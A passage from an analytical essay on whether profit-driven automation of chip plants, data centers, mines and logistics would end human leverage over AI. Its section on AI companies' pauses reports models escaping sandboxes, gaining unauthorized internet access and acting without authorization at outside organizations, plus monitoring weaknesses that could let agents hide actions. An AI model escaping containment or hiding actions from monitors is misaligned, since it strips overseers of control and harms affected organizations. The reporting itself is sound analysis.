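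However, firms bear some of the cost of losing their experts. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses the Layoff Trap model to consider the possibility that automation also makes displaced workers harder to re-employ. If the firms are identical, this does not change the automation rates or the corrective tax. But the paper treats the loss of workers' capability as a cost to the firm that caused it. A chip plant that dismissed its experienced technicians might be helpless if an AI system failed or its supplier doubled the price, so a prudent owner would want to keep a few of them, which would preserve some human leverage by accident. But the owner would keep only as many as the plant's own safety required, and would let them go once the AI had proved reliable and several suppliers offered it.

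A company's owners also lose leverage, but their share of the loss is small. If everyone alive has an equal stake, a company's million shareholders together bear about one part in 8,000 of the loss. Governments would take more of the loss into account, but still not most of it. The United States has roughly 4 percent of the world's people, so an American government that cared only about its own citizens would ignore about 96 percent of the loss.

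The extension also simplifies by giving every task in a firm the same h. In practice, replacing one technician among a thousand hardly changes what the others could achieve by refusing to work, while replacing the last one ends that leverage. The value of leverage also depends on how AI systems turn out. People who were certain that AI would always serve them would have little use for leverage over it, so h is best understood as the value of a kind of insurance. A firm that automates a task takes away some of everyone's insurance, but nobody complains to the firm, at least until someone needs that protection.

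### What tilts the choice toward machines

How far a firm automates depends on how much it saves and how hard the AI is to integrate, and both are likely to shift in favor of machines. Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms to adopt AI. One is competitive pressure, which they expect to extend well beyond routine work to decisions about investment and supply chains, as AI systems come to make those decisions faster and better than managers.

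Firms also automate because AI is easy to copy. A crystal grower learns the craft over years of apprenticeship, and when he retires, his replacement has to start again. Once an AI system can do the job, its owner can run it at any number of plants, day and night, for the cost of the computing power. The first company to automate crystal growing might spend a fortune on it, but the hundredth would spend far less. In the model, k therefore falls as more firms automate. Kulveit and colleagues also expect investors to favor businesses that can expand without hiring.

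Firms can also use much AI without a large upfront commitment. Banerjee and Wang point out that a model's developer pays to train it, and customers then pay by usage and can stop when they run out of orders. A firm with a human team has to meet payroll even in bad months. This advantage of AI applies best to desk work, such as planning maintenance or designing circuits, whereas a mine still has to buy or lease its robots.

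Lighter regulation adds to the saving. An employer has to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow workplace safety rules for its staff, and no law limits a robot's working hours. Kulveit and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe AI as operating in a regulatory vacuum by comparison, because industrial robots have to meet machine-safety standards.

The fourth incentive takes effect before AI can do the work. If people expect AI to take over a trade, fewer of them will spend years learning it and fewer firms will pay to train them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes the expectation self-fulfilling. The resulting shortage of experts might increase human leverage for a while, since those who remained would be hard to replace. But it would also make them expensive, which would give their employers a stronger reason to automate the job.

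Taxes may further encourage firms to automate. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates an effective US tax rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labor. Its estimate for software and equipment is about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

Such a difference in taxes can change whether a firm hires a worker or buys a machine. Suppose a worker would do a job for $75 and a machine could do it for $80. Without taxes, the firm would hire the worker. If taxes add $25 to the cost of the worker and $4 to the cost of the machine, the firm buys the machine, even though it is the more wasteful way to do the job. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that automation does the least good in tasks like this, because the worker and the machine cost the firm nearly the same before taxes and the worker still loses the job.

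About half of the fall in the tax on machines came from more generous rules for deducting their cost. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a summary of the research, singles out bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct much of an investment at once instead of over its useful life. A company that pays tax at 21 percent and deducts the whole price of a $100 robot immediately saves $21 in tax. The government in effect pays 21 percent of the price and later collects 21 percent of what the robot earns, so the tax doesn't reduce the return on the company's own $79. If the company also borrows the money and deducts the interest, the tax system can subsidize the purchase.

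Under the 2017 law, this write-off shrank each year from 2023. In July 2025 Congress restored it in full, made it permanent and extended it to many new factory buildings. So the 5 percent that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated for the years just after 2017 is probably a better guide to the present than their figure for the 2010s. The owner of a data center gets the write-off, but a firm that pays for AI by usage does not. That firm deducts its fees as it would wages, though it owes no payroll tax on them.

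Critics dispute that the tax code is biased. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* argues that it depends on what counts as a neutral tax. A pure income tax would tax returns on savings at the same rate as wages, and by that standard American law is lenient toward capital. A pure consumption tax would exempt the ordinary return on savings, so by that standard even 5 percent is too much. The essay also points out that making robots takes the work of engineers, who often pay higher tax rates than the people their robots might replace. That is a fair point, though it does not change the costs a mine owner compares when choosing between a machine and a miner.

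Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that Acemoglu and colleagues overlook what people do after a machine takes over their work. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine may do something more useful in the same store. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite some evidence for this side. A comparison of American counties found that those more exposed to bonus depreciation had 2 percent more employment and 3.3 percent more investment than less exposed ones, with no change in wages. Cheaper equipment helps a business expand as well as replace people, and a tax break that speeds up the building of chip plants creates jobs building and running them.

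Even if the tax bias toward automation is real, it explains only a small part of automation. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that moving to the best possible taxes would raise employment by about 4 percent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent. American tax law also doesn't directly apply to a chip plant in Taiwan or a gallium refinery in China. Taxes may bring some decisions forward by a few years, but a firm that could save 70 percent on a task would automate it under almost any tax code.

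### Whether AI companies ever hold back

In 2026, AI companies sometimes gave up an advantage for the sake of safety, which none of them would do if the prisoner's dilemma described them exactly.

In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but now it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning in the right-hand column of the table, where a firm that holds back while its rivals continue ends up worse off without stopping them.

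But within months both Anthropic and OpenAI did hold back. In August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training the same month. In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

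OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a security overhaul that cut its training systems off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the result as an offline world for its models to train in. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

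These pauses slowed OpenAI in a race, so they count against any claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But they fit the theory of externalities quite well, because a company has reason to prevent harm that it bears itself. When a company's own model escapes and breaks into other people's computers, much of the harm comes back to the company as lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

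Anthropic's latest delay is harder to explain this way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that no safety incident caused it. Amodei said the company had decided to demand a higher standard of safety than it had yet reached. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

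Anthropic made this announcement less than two weeks after going public, when a cautious management might have avoided bad news. The shares rose 16 percent that day, so investors did not punish the delay. The rise does not prove that they approved of it, because they had other reasons to buy, including a favorable rating from a broker and the company's entry into a major share index. Going slower may also make commercial sense. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the article, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks that a slowdown would suit the AI companies. Each new model costs far more than the last, and investors could see a clearer route to profit if the companies stopped spending billions on an endless race.

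These decisions restrained the development of new models but not automation. OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing models, which customers could still use to replace people. During its September pause, OpenAI even had teams of AI agents do some of the security work by trying to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws that human testers might otherwise have had to look for.

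The proposals in Amodei's essay come closest to restraint on automation. According to UA.News, he suggests that a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later models. That would keep human researchers necessary for a little longer in one part of the AI production chain. He proposes exceptions for safety work and wants the rule to have the force of law.

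He explained that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law." OpenAI's researchers also want industry-wide rules, because they fear that careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. An agreement among rivals to slow down could count as illegal collusion, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company would get fewer chip orders if there were fewer new models, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

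Critics say that companies such as Anthropic ask for regulation because it would hamper their competitors, and that may be part of the motive. Still, the people who have tried holding back say they cannot keep it up alone, as Falk and Tsoukalas would lead one to expect. And AI companies have stronger reasons than most to be careful, because their own models can embarrass or ruin them, a risk that a mine owner doesn't face when buying a digging machine.

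## How far the work behind AI has been automated

As of late 2026, machines in the AI production chain are good at carrying things, counting them and watching for problems, but people still do most of the repairs. A few data centers have begun trials of robots that plug in network cables, while operators complain that they can't find enough qualified staff.

Automation and hiring can grow together. Suppose a company runs 100 megawatts of data centers with 100 technicians. It buys robots that halve the number of technicians needed per megawatt, then expands to 400 megawatts. It now employs 200 technicians, twice as many as before. We can't tell from either change whether the data centers could keep running if all 200 people stayed at home. The minimum human workforce depends on that, and it is much harder to find out than how many robots a company has bought.

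### Technicians and their robots

Data center technicians spend much of their time on small physical jobs, such as swapping network cables, restarting frozen servers, and reseating components (pulling them out and pushing them back in so that they make proper contact). Meta is trying to get robots to do all three. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes an investigation by WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers.

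Meta already uses some robots routinely, but for simpler work. They move heavy server racks and track inventory at sites including Iowa and Virginia, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. The inventory robots struggle with corners and cables in their way, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. They also have to stop to recharge, and workers still have to move some of them between buildings by hand.

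The repair robots are still in trials. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing two two-armed machines from Watney Robotics on cabling in Altoona, Iowa. They are slower than people and work under human supervision. Meta is also trying an arm made by Kinova for cutting and restoring power to servers. The simplest device in the program presses the power button on a Mac Mini. At Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, ABB machines reseat components, each using an arm mounted on something like a scissor lift.

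If robots learn to swap cables reliably, as much as 80 percent of the work in some jobs could disappear, according to a Meta worker whom TechRepublic cites from the WIRED investigation. That figure is one person's guess, and ACS's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* gives a slightly different version, in which such tasks take up 80 percent of many workers' days. Even if the estimate is right, a team of ten would still have enough work for two technicians, who would probably be left with the more awkward tasks.

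Meta replies that it needs more skilled workers and aims to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. This is consistent with the technician's fear, because those trades build and maintain the power and cooling systems. Meta could hire thousands of them while needing fewer people to swap cables.

The most advanced equipment may be the hardest for robots to maintain. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are built for AI. If robots learn to maintain ordinary servers first, a company could automate much of its data center work without making AI much less dependent on people. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim, told WIRED she had seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

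### Why plugging in a cable is hard

Unplugging a cable, wiping the end and plugging it back in is easy for a person but hard for a robot, because the cable bends unpredictably, the gripper blocks the camera's view of the connector, and the neighboring cables may be less than a millimeter away.

*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a robot could learn this job. The researchers, who work for the chip and sensor maker Analog Devices, had first programmed a robot arm in the traditional way on a standard test board for cable assembly, with separate steps for finding the board, finding the connector, planning the movement and checking the fit. The robot worked under controlled conditions, but changes in lighting could disrupt it. Even switching to a similar connector with a different number of contacts required a lot of recalibration and reprogramming.

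So they switched to teaching by example. They built a small copy of a data center's network panel, where the robot had to grasp a fiber-optic connector, pull it out, press its end against a cleaning pad, and put it back in the same port. An operator steered the robot through each phase of the job about 100 times, and a model then learned to turn camera images and the arm's position into movements.

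He and colleagues gave each combination of sensors 48 attempts. With one camera on its wrist, the robot completed both the grasp and the insertion in 36 percent of attempts. Adding a second color camera with a view of the whole scene raised this to 76 percent. Analog Devices' own depth sensor was also tested and did not perform best, which makes the result easier to trust. With so few attempts, though, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

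The robot also had the easiest version of the test, with every other port on the panel empty, because its two-fingered gripper was too clumsy to work among neighboring cables. Real panels are full, and a robot that knocks out a neighboring cable can cause a new fault while fixing the old one. Operators want their data centers running more than 99.99 percent of the time. Still, adding one camera roughly doubled the success rate, so further progress need not be slow.

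Microsoft's researchers have used robots on crowded panels to handle optical transceivers, small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light for a fiber-optic cable and back again. Microsoft's *CRAFT* describes a design in which one arm slides a chopstick-inspired tool between the cables to part them, and a second arm then inserts the transceiver into the cleared port. The team has also used a robot to remove and replace all the connectors on a switch from one of Nvidia's GB200 systems. The team calls the success rate high but gives no figure.

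The group's long-term aim is a fully automated data center, but for now it has prototypes. A prototype that can replace every connector on a switch in a workshop might still fail in a live server hall. A technician there also has to decide which connector to replace, work out why a replacement doesn't fix the fault, and notice when the cause is something else, such as a leaking pipe.

### Patrol robots and the price of a guard

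Automated inspection has moved further into ordinary use. Boston Dynamics sells a four-legged robot called Spot, which can walk through a building, climb stairs and detect leaks, overheating equipment or unusual noises. In *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs*, Jacobs describes how Novva Data Centers uses a team of them at its main site in Utah to check equipment and alert technicians when something looks wrong. The United States has about 5,000 data centers, but Ghost Robotics, a competitor whose machines mostly patrol outside, claimed only a "handful" of data center sites.

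Spot costs $175,000 to $300,000. According to Jacobs, Boston Dynamics executive Merry Frayne said most customers recover the price within 18 months. Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, gives the company's estimate as two years. Both accounts draw on the same interview with Business Insider, so they count as a single claim from the seller.

The claim is plausible only if the robot saves somebody's wages. Jacobs puts the cost of a human guard at around $150,000 a year. If a robot made one guard unnecessary, the cheapest Spot would pay for itself in 14 months and the most expensive in 24, not counting repairs or staff to watch the video. But Ghost Robotics says its machines assist guards and don't replace them. A company that buys a robot and keeps its guard saves no wages, so it would have to recover the money another way, perhaps by using the robot to catch a leak before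 it ruins a row of servers.

People still watch the video and decide how to respond. A patrol robot can reduce the number of guards on a large campus, but guards never had most of the leverage. A data center could run for a long time without anyone patrolling the fence, much longer than it could without anyone to repair the cooling.

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Hyperscale Data, an American company, bought 143 of them from the Chinese firm AgiBot for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each, and planned to put them in its Michigan data center. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов* ("Hyperscale Data will open a 'school' for humanoid robots") that the first 30 were due to go to a training laboratory and learn alongside people. The robots' planned duties included helping to run the building, but also collecting data and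 training models. The company also has the right to resell the robots under its own brand, so the site may be partly a showroom.

### Few permanent jobs, with or without robots

Data centers employed few people for their size even before anyone tried to automate the technicians' work. Meta expects its $50 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana to create 7,500 jobs during construction and 1,000 permanent ones, according to ACS. That is one permanent job for every $50 million. Data Centre Geeks, an analysis firm that ACS cites, found that AI data centers typically employ 15 to 300 people, and that a large, efficient one creates one lasting job for every $33 million invested.

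ACS suggests that automation helps explain why Hyperion will need so few permanent workers. Automation may reduce staffing in future, but two supervised robots in Iowa can't have had much effect on a staffing plan in Louisiana. Jobs per dollar is also a poor measure of automation, because chips make up much of the cost of an AI data center. If Nvidia doubled its prices, the number of jobs per dollar would fall sharply even if no technician lost any work.

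These job figures are also forecasts rather than counts of people at work, and they often come from developers who want a community to welcome them. For a planned site in Queensland, where Anthropic is to be the main tenant, the Data Centre Geeks benchmark implies around 700 permanent jobs, while the developers promise 1,400 in operations alone. Someone could settle the matter in a few years by counting the staff, including contractors, and dividing by the megawatts in use.

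### Robots for jobs nobody has filled

The best independent evidence on data center staffing comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centers. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 800 owners and operators in April and May. More than half reported difficulty finding qualified candidates, and about seven in ten said their management was at least somewhat concerned about a lack of qualified staff.

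Data center operators have been hiring more people and spending more on salaries. In an Uptime Institute staffing survey (2025), 34 percent of respondents said their data centers had made more new hires that year. Salary spending rose at 55 percent of organizations and fell at 8 percent. Turnover was highest among junior and mid-level operations staff. Uptime Institute's *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis* (2025) lists hiring among operators' three greatest challenges, along with cutting costs and waiting for equipment deliveries.

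Builders of American data centers also face a severe shortage of electricians, plumbers, and heating and cooling technicians, which raises costs and delays projects, according to ThinkSet Magazine's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). The magazine belongs to a consultancy that advises on construction disputes, so it has some interest in the problem, but its account fits what the operators report.

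A shortage of workers gives existing workers more bargaining power, but it also gives their employers a reason to automate that has little to do with wages. A firm that can't find a person to hire compares the cost of a machine with the cost of leaving the work undone. Suppose a technician would cost $100,000 a year and a robot $150,000. The firm would rather hire the technician, but if it can't fill the post and the delay would cost it $1 million in lost business, the robot is worth buying.

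When a robot fills a vacancy, employment doesn't fall and nobody loses a job, so nobody has much reason to protest. This is probably the easiest way for a company to automate, and it may be the most common way that people gradually lose leverage while the industry is booming. A young electrician entering the trade sees plenty of work and rising pay, but can't know how many jobs went to robots without ever being advertised.

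Operators are nonetheless cautious about handing control to AI. Donnellan and colleagues found that expectations of AI's benefits in operations fell slightly in 2026. Operators trust it most for low-risk uses such as analyzing sensor readings and predicting which equipment will need maintenance, which a person usually then does. The buildings will also slow automation. More than a quarter of respondents work in data centers over 15 years old, which were designed for human technicians.

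### Power, construction and mining

Powering the new data centers requires a lot of construction, and some of it suits machines very well. Ticong (2026), in *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, reports that machines from Built Robotics are helping to build solar power for Hyperion by installing the piles that hold up the panels. A large solar farm needs thousands of piles at measured intervals across an open field, and a machine can use satellite positioning to find where each one goes.

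The robots are in use on a real site, but they do only one repetitive step, the piling. Other crews still have to mount panels, run cables and connect the farm to the grid, and the data center it supplies is expected to need thousands of construction workers of its own. Faster piling may only let the electricians start sooner. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, also wants to use robots to build data centers faster, mainly in the United States, according to ServerNews.

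A power station with nobody on site can still depend completely on people. Once a solar farm or a small hydroelectric station is running, it may be unstaffed most days, but operators in a distant control room start and stop the equipment, and a crew drives out when something breaks. Operators could not, for example, have cleared the fallen trees from the power lines around Spruce Pine by remote control.

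Automation has gone further in mining than in construction. Since 2018, Rio Tinto has routinely run iron-ore trains about 2.4 kilometers long from its mines in Western Australia toward the coast with no driver aboard for most of each journey. Staff in Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometers away, monitor the trains. Driverless trucks also routinely carry ore in several of the company's mines.

But the railway still needs people to mend track and service locomotives, and the mines need people to maintain the trucks, set explosives and fix the crushers. Automation took away much of the train drivers' leverage and gave some to a smaller control-room team, because a few people walking out of one building in Perth might now stop a whole network.

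### Chip plants and server lines

A modern chip plant looks almost empty of people. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers in sealed pods, usually 25 to a pod. Software decides which machine each pod goes to next, and a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months. People used to push the wafers on carts, but most of that work disappeared from the leading plants years before the current AI boom, partly because people shed dust and dust ruins chips.

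The remaining people look after the machines. Technicians clean them, replace worn parts and fix faults. Process engineers study the finished wafers and adjust temperatures, gas flows and timings when too many chips fail. Equipment makers such as ASML also station engineers at customers' plants. Their work draws on the unwritten know-how that Timothy B. Lee stressed.

TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, has some of the most automated plants in the world, but it had more employees per wafer shipped in 2024 than in 2019. By the company's own count, its workforce grew from about 51,000 at the end of 2019 to more than 83,000 at the end of 2024, an increase of over 60 percent. The number of wafers it shipped rose by less than 30 percent over the same years.

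The comparison can't show whether human work inside an existing plant was shrinking. A wafer of the latest chips takes more steps and sells for far more than an older one, and TSMC's sales more than doubled. Some of the new employees were also doing research or preparing plants in Arizona and Japan that had barely begun production. A better measure would be the hours that technicians and engineers spend in a plant per processing step, but chipmakers don't publish them.

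Assembling the finished chips into servers takes more human labor. Workers fit boards, hoses and cables into a metal tray and test the result. Foxconn, which assembles many of Nvidia's AI servers, announced in 2025 that it would start using humanoid robots in its new Houston plant within months. Reuters had reported that the company was training them to pick up objects, insert cables and do assembly work. This was still a plan, and it would count as routine use once Foxconn could show how many servers the robots had assembled and how often a person had to step in.

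Engineers can also eliminate a task by redesigning the product. Nvidia says that the cable-free server trays in its Rubin systems are up to 18 times faster to assemble and service than those of the previous generation. That is the seller's own figure, but a tray without cables does not need a person or a dexterous robot to plug them in. Hardware designers may remove some of the cables from a crowded panel while roboticists are still working out how to handle them.

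### Dark factories and humanoid robots

Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association. China installed more than half of them. The consultancy Deloitte, in a report cited by Angelo, puts annual sales at roughly 500,000 and describes them as flat since 2021. The number of robots in use is still growing because most of the old ones keep working. The federation counted more than 4.6 million at the end of 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier.

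Deloitte expects annual sales of industrial robots to double to one million by 2030, but four years of flat sales are a reason to be cautious about that forecast. They are also some reason to doubt that recent advances in AI have already transformed factory work. Either those advances have not yet reached factories on a large scale, or companies are getting more out of about the same number of new robots, and sales figures alone can't show which.

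Even South Korea, which has the world's highest density of industrial robots, had only about one for every ten manufacturing workers in 2023. Most of these robots weld, paint, or move parts along a fixed path. They do this precisely and without tiring, as long as someone has arranged for each part to arrive in the right place.

A "dark" factory can run with the lights off because nobody works on the production floor. At Fanuc, a Japanese company, robots have been building other robots since 2001 and can run unattended for up to 30 days. Xiaomi describes its phone plant in Beijing as a dark factory that can make ten million phones a year.

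The term "dark factory" describes only the production floor. People still design the products, repair the machines, deal with suppliers and reprogram the line when a new model arrives. Fanuc employs thousands of people after a quarter of a century of dark production, and Chinese manufacturers as a whole employ something like 100 million. Companies that advertise a dark factory rarely publish a full list of who still works there, including outside maintenance contractors, so outsiders can't tell whether a plant needs five people or five hundred.

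Fanuc's figure of 30 days is still the most useful number here, because it measures how long a factory can run with no one present, and few companies publish a comparable figure. A month is long enough to outlast many strikes, but it is very short compared with running without people permanently.

Humanoid robots could in theory take over jobs designed for the human body without anyone rebuilding the factory. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. Shipments are a poor guide to how much work humanoids do, because many of the robots went to laboratories, schools, shows and training centers. The 30 that Hyperscale Data planned to send to its robot school would also count as shipments.

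One of the better-documented trials took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure, an American robot maker, says its machines loaded more than 90,000 metal parts there and ran for more than 1,250 hours, helping to produce over 30,000 cars. Those hours are fewer than one full-time employee works in a year, and the job was to place sheet-metal parts in a fixture for another robot to weld.

### Warehouses, trucks and ports

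By mid-2025 Amazon had more than a million warehouse robots and about 1.5 million employees. In 2024 it opened a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, with far more robots than its earlier ones. Del Rey (2024), in *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout*, called the wider program "a grand labor experiment." Few of Amazon's warehouses belong to the AI production chain, but they show what a rich company can automate when it controls the building, the software and the machines.

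In October 2025, the New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that Amazon's robotics team hoped to avoid more than 600,000 hires by 2033 while the company sold about twice as many products. Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, already employed about a quarter fewer workers than it would have needed without robots. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, and that it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holidays.

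Both sides could be right. If Amazon doubled its sales with the same number of employees, each item would take half as much human work without the company dismissing anyone. The jobs Amazon never created would not appear in statistics, only in internal plans like those the newspaper obtained. The "quarter fewer" figure for Shreveport is a similar estimate, because it compares the warehouse with a hypothetical one that has fewer robots.

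Driverless trucks have carried freight commercially in Texas since the spring of 2025, when Aurora began runs between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, though it said the truck didn't need one. Aurora later told investors to expect more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The United States has around three million tractor-trailers. State laws still determine where a truck may travel without a driver.

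Driverless trucks mostly drive on highways, between depots where people load, inspect and refuel them. Much of the freight that AI depends on goes to places that are harder to reach, such as a building site where a transformer has to go through a muddy gate. A company could automate most of the country's truck miles and still need drivers to finish these deliveries.

Some ports have used automated equipment for decades. At the fourth phase of Shanghai's Yangshan port, which opened in 2017, driverless vehicles carry containers between the ships and the stacks, and crane operators work from a control room. But the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automation mainly saves labor, so it appeals most where wages are high, but dockworkers in those places have often won contracts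 that restrict it.

A company can sharply reduce the number of people on a port's quay, but the port still needs mechanics and crane operators, who now work indoors. A strike by either group could still hold up shipments of chips and transformers.

### The figures nobody publishes

The available numbers mostly count the robots companies have bought and the people they have hired. Neither measures the fewest people who could do the work. The stage-by-stage survey that Ajeya Cotra wants would come closer if it recorded how many hours people, including contractors, work for each megawatt, wafer or ton of ore. The hours per unit would show whether machines were replacing human work, and the total hours would show whether growth in output was offsetting that reduction.

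A count of how often people have to step in would be just as useful. A robot that replaces cables on its own for a month is very different from one that needs help every hour, though a press release would list each as one robot. Meta presumably has such records for its Watney machines, since any company testing robots has good reason to log their failures. But it has little incentive to share them with its competitors or its own technicians.

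Other sites could use a measure like Fanuc's 30 days. A data center operator, for example, could record the longest period in which nobody touched the equipment, how much computing power was lost by the end of it, and why someone finally had to go in. Repeating this over several years would show whether the site was becoming less dependent on people or merely employing fewer of them. It would still leave out the people at other companies who make the spare parts.

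Labor disputes already produce a rough count of indispensable workers. Before a strike, employers and unions often argue about the fewest people who must stay at work to keep a plant safe, and sometimes a court decides, as one did during the Samsung dispute in 2026. These minimums usually cover safety and the protection of equipment, so they leave out other workers needed to keep producing chips. But they come from people who know the plant and have to name particular jobs. If the same chip plant had to set a minimum again in 2031, the two lists would be better evidence of what its robots had changed than robot demonstrations would be.

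## Whether profit alone would remove the last human workers

A chip plant might need fewer workers every year and still always need some, because a firm can profit from automating most of a job but lose money automating the rest. Commerce alone would end human leverage over AI only if firms could profit from automating nearly everything in the AI production chain, including awkward tasks that take someone a few hours a week.

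Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient, if it ever does. Cotra thinks it's more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in January 2026 that it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within twenty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. His median forecast is fifty years. Lee said his forecast came from a strong intuition, formed while reporting on robots, that things in the physical world take longer than people expect. Cotra's forecast is also a judgment, so the reasons behind both forecasts are more useful than the numbers.

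### Hands, minds and worn-out elbows

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots do little useful work. Cotra suspects that they are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If she is right, a better AI system could make existing robots useful, and manufacturers would only have to expand current production.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and moves very precisely. Robots can learn to dance fairly easily, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues, as she understood it, that engineers don't yet have sensors that capture what a hand feels, so they can't gather the data to teach a robot touch. She added that others point to self-driving cars, which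 have nothing as good as a human eye but manage by supplementing their cameras with radar and lasers. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also argues that hardware isn't the main obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with such arms too. Amputees farm and weld using hooks with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples suggest that an intelligent operator can do a lot with a crude hand. But Binder concedes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, and an amputee with a hook still has the rest of a human body to work with.

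The cable-handling experiment at Analog Devices gives some support to both sides. A second camera helped the robot a great deal, but its hand was still too clumsy for a crowded panel.

Lee also worries about wear. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. He says a robot won't be economical if a motor in its elbow wears out every week and it has to go back to the factory.

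Frequent breakdowns can make a robot unprofitable, as a calculation with Binder's figures shows. He supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of human labor that costs $30 an hour. It does $30,000 worth of work in 1,000 hours, so it pays for itself in six weeks. But if it broke down every week and each repair cost $5,000, it would do only about $5,000 worth of work between repairs and would never pay for itself. With one such repair a year, it would do more than $250,000 worth of work between breakdowns. A mine owner might therefore turn down a dexterous, intelligent robot because its elbow fails too often.

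### Robots that worked but didn't spread

Six years before the debate, Lee went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why. He doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough, but he guesses that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable, that people still had to maintain them, and that deliveries earned too little.

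His other example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Ten years ago, he says, its software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99 percent, but nobody could predict how long it would take to cut errors by a factor of 100. The software now works, but Lee still expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. Brooks thinks that working at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. A Waymo he took in San Francisco dropped him in the wrong place after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

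Lee therefore allows 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot with all the abilities of a human body and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Cotra asked him whether he would extrapolate if production of good enough robots began to double every year. He agreed that costs fall predictably once manufacturing expands, but said this wouldn't necessarily solve the repair problem.

If production doubled every year from the 13,000 or so humanoids shipped in 2025, manufacturers would have made about 13 million by the end of 2034 and 106 million by the end of 2037, not counting losses from wear. Needing a hundred million robots rather than ten million would therefore add only three years. It matters much more whether today's robots are the start of a trend, which Lee doubts, and whether demand would double every year, which it apparently didn't for Starship.

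### The last one percent of a job

Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid and can do most of the work, as long as somebody brings it parts and repairs it. The firm then expands, using the same combination of robots and workers. An industry that automated 99 percent of its work and then grew a hundredfold would employ as many people as before, and it still couldn't operate without them.

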